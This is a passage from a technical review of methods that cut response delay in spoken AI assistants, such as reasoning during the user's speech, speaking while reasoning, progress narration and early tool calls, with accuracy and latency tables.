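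| Method | No reasoning | Full reasoning, then speech | With the method | Silence cut from | Silence cut to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning while the user speaks | 75.5% | 84.0% | 78.5% | 43 s | 0.3 s |
| Reasoning while the system speaks | 70.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 762 tokens | 0 tokens |
| Speaking the progress aloud | 74.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 12.8 s | 0.4 s |

Each row uses a different model, and Ao and colleagues left out the plain sums, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Wu and colleagues measured delay in tokens. At 40 tokens a second, 762 tokens would take about 19 seconds.

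**While the user speaks.** Zou and colleagues' system works on a live transcript, which grows as the user talks. The steps are these.

1. A small classifier reads the transcript so far and decides whether the user has said enough to be worth reasoning about. It ignores "um" and half-finished phrases.
2. When it fires, a language model called the Thinker writes a short record with a corrected version of the request, the important quantities and a plan.
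3. At the same time, a second copy of the model, the Speaker, drafts an answer using the Thinker's previous record.
4. If the user changes the request, the software stops the Speaker but keeps the Thinker's record.
5. When the user finishes, the Speaker replies from what is already there.

The classifier avoids many wasted attempts. On hard problems from VERA, an earlier method that drafted a new answer at every fragment of speech made about 177 attempts per question, and new words interrupted 99 per cent of them. With the classifier, Zou and colleagues needed between two and three attempts per question, and few of those failed.

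The system loses more accuracy on questions that need more reasoning. On BigBench Audio, a mixed set of spoken puzzles, it scored 71.9 per cent, against 73.8 with full reasoning and 55.0 with none, so it kept nine-tenths of the gain. On the maths and science problems from VERA, it scored 6.9 per cent, against 18.5 with full reasoning and 4.4 with none. The VERA questions take about 40 seconds to read aloud, but the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, needed more than three minutes to reason and produce its first sentence, so speech could not cover the whole delay.

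The gain was also small on questions that Zou and colleagues wrote to include hesitations and changes of mind. The system scored 62.6 per cent on these, against 76.3 per cent for full reasoning. It faces the same difficulty here that Laban and colleagues found in text, where facts that arrive late overturn conclusions a model has already drawn.

Wu and colleagues run two copies of one model side by side so that the system can reason while it speaks. One copy writes the reasoning, 80 tokens at a time. The other produces the speech, and before each new stretch it receives all the reasoning written so far.

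| What the system has said so far | What the reasoning has reached |
|---|---|
| The hair started at 16 inches, and Robin cut off 11 | Nothing yet |
| … so 16 minus 11 is 5 inches. Then his | The length after the cut is 5 |
| … hair grew by 12 inches, so 5 plus 12 equals | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| … 17 inches | A check of the wording, and the answer 17 |

The opening only repeats the question, so the system can safely say it before it has done any reasoning, and each result appears in the reasoning before the system has to say it. The reply is also a chain of thought itself, since the system says its intermediate results before the answer. The listener doesn't wait for speech to begin but has to hear the steps first.

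When the system wrote 80 tokens of reasoning before it spoke, it scored 93.9 per cent, slightly more than with the full trace. Speaking at once lowered scores on word problems only slightly. The drop was largest on plain sums, from 89.0 per cent with full reasoning to 77.3, because a sum has no story to repeat and the system reaches the hard part almost immediately. Without any reasoning it scored 47.6 on sums, so speaking at once still kept most of the gain from reasoning. On the harder English part of a broader conversation test, the system scored 74.8 out of 100 when it spoke at once, 83.3 when it reasoned first and 65.1 when it did not reason.

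Ao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, let the main model write out its full reasoning and added a much smaller model that talks in the meantime. The small model speaks one sentence as soon as the user has finished, to show that it has understood the question. It speaks again when the reasoning reaches an interim conclusion or the audio is about to run out. Once the reasoning ends, the software cancels any sentence it hasn't started playing, lets the current one finish, and gives the main model the text of everything the user has heard, so that the answer is consistent with it.

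This lowered accuracy by about one point overall and two on multi-step problems. In a blind comparison on 50 problems, three judges preferred it to silence in 85 per cent of cases.

However, the answer itself comes later. On average, the system kept talking for 4.3 seconds after the reasoning had finished, or 19.9 seconds without the rule for cancelling sentences. Faster models make this trade-off worse. At 160 tokens a second, the silent trace in this experiment would probably last only about three seconds, while the spoken sentences added 5.7 seconds, so a short pause would get the user to the answer sooner.

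Progress reports can also expose a wrong assumption early. In one problem, Julia's leaking boat takes on two litres for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The system assumed that "64 seconds" was a misprint for 64 feet and said so. In a staged continuation, the user corrected it, and the system calculated that the shore was 80 feet away and the boat had taken on 16 litres. Ao and colleagues present this as a possible use but did not test it, because their system can't yet handle interruptions.

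### Calling tools before the user has finished

In customer service calls, the agent also has to wait for its tools. If a caller gives an order number and then spends ten seconds describing a damaged parcel, the agent can look up the order during those ten seconds. In *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues have the agent start such tool calls before the caller finishes speaking.

Every half-second, the software starts a run of a small model on the latest transcript, with at most two runs going at once. A run can do nothing, note some reasoning or request a tool. Its notes and the tool's results go into a shared record that later runs can read, so a second tool call can use the result of the first before the user has stopped talking. When the user finishes, the software cancels anything unfinished. A larger model then reads the whole request, checks the record against it, keeps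 the results that still apply and makes any missing calls.

The researchers compared this method with an earlier one that gives each run a fixed window and discards anything that arrives late, and with three ordinary cascades that start work only when the user stops speaking. One of their tests, FDBench v3, uses recordings with natural hesitations.

| System | Tasks completed | Final answer begins after |
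|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Speech-to-Speech, which waits | 75% | more than 8 s |
| Pipecat, the fastest system that waits | 63% | about 8.1 s |
| Fixed windows | 57% | 6.9 s |
| Heartbeat Thinking | 65% | 4.4 s |

The new method nearly halved the delay of the fastest cascade, but completed ten percentage points fewer tasks than the most accurate one. It did better than all three cascades on another test of tool calls and slightly worse on questions that need a web search, so its accuracy relative to the cascades varies by test. In 4.0 per cent of the FDBench recordings, the final model called the tools correctly but still answered from a wrong or outdated result.

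Four seconds is still a long pause on the telephone. Early tool calls are also safest when they only look up information. If a caller asks to cancel an order and then decides to keep it, an early search would do no harm, but an early cancellation would.

### Voice models from the second half of 2026

Commercial systems have moved towards the same division of labour. OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026. According to a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026), GPT-Live passed questions that needed a web search or long reasoning to GPT-5.5 in the background while it kept the conversation going. In September, OpenAI made the model available to developers, who can pair it with other models and tools (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Days later, Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Live along with a version called Extended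 Thinking (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*).

VERA, τ-voice and DuplexWorld tested none of these models, so their results can't show whether the gap between text and speech has narrowed. It has probably narrowed for hard questions with short answers, because handing the reasoning to GPT-5 recovered most of the loss on VERA's maths problems, and GPT-Live has a stronger model behind it. But in the same experiment, information was lost between the reasoning model and the speaking one, and a voice model also has to detect that a problem is hard before handing it over.

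The evidence of progress is weaker for service calls. The best score was higher in DuplexWorld than in τ-voice's realistic audio, but the tasks differ, and DuplexWorld has no text score for comparison. Text models have also improved since GPT-5 reached 85 per cent, so voice systems could have become much better without closing the gap with text. To measure that gap, researchers would have to give a new voice model and the text model behind it the same tasks, and record how long the caller waits for the first word and for the answer.
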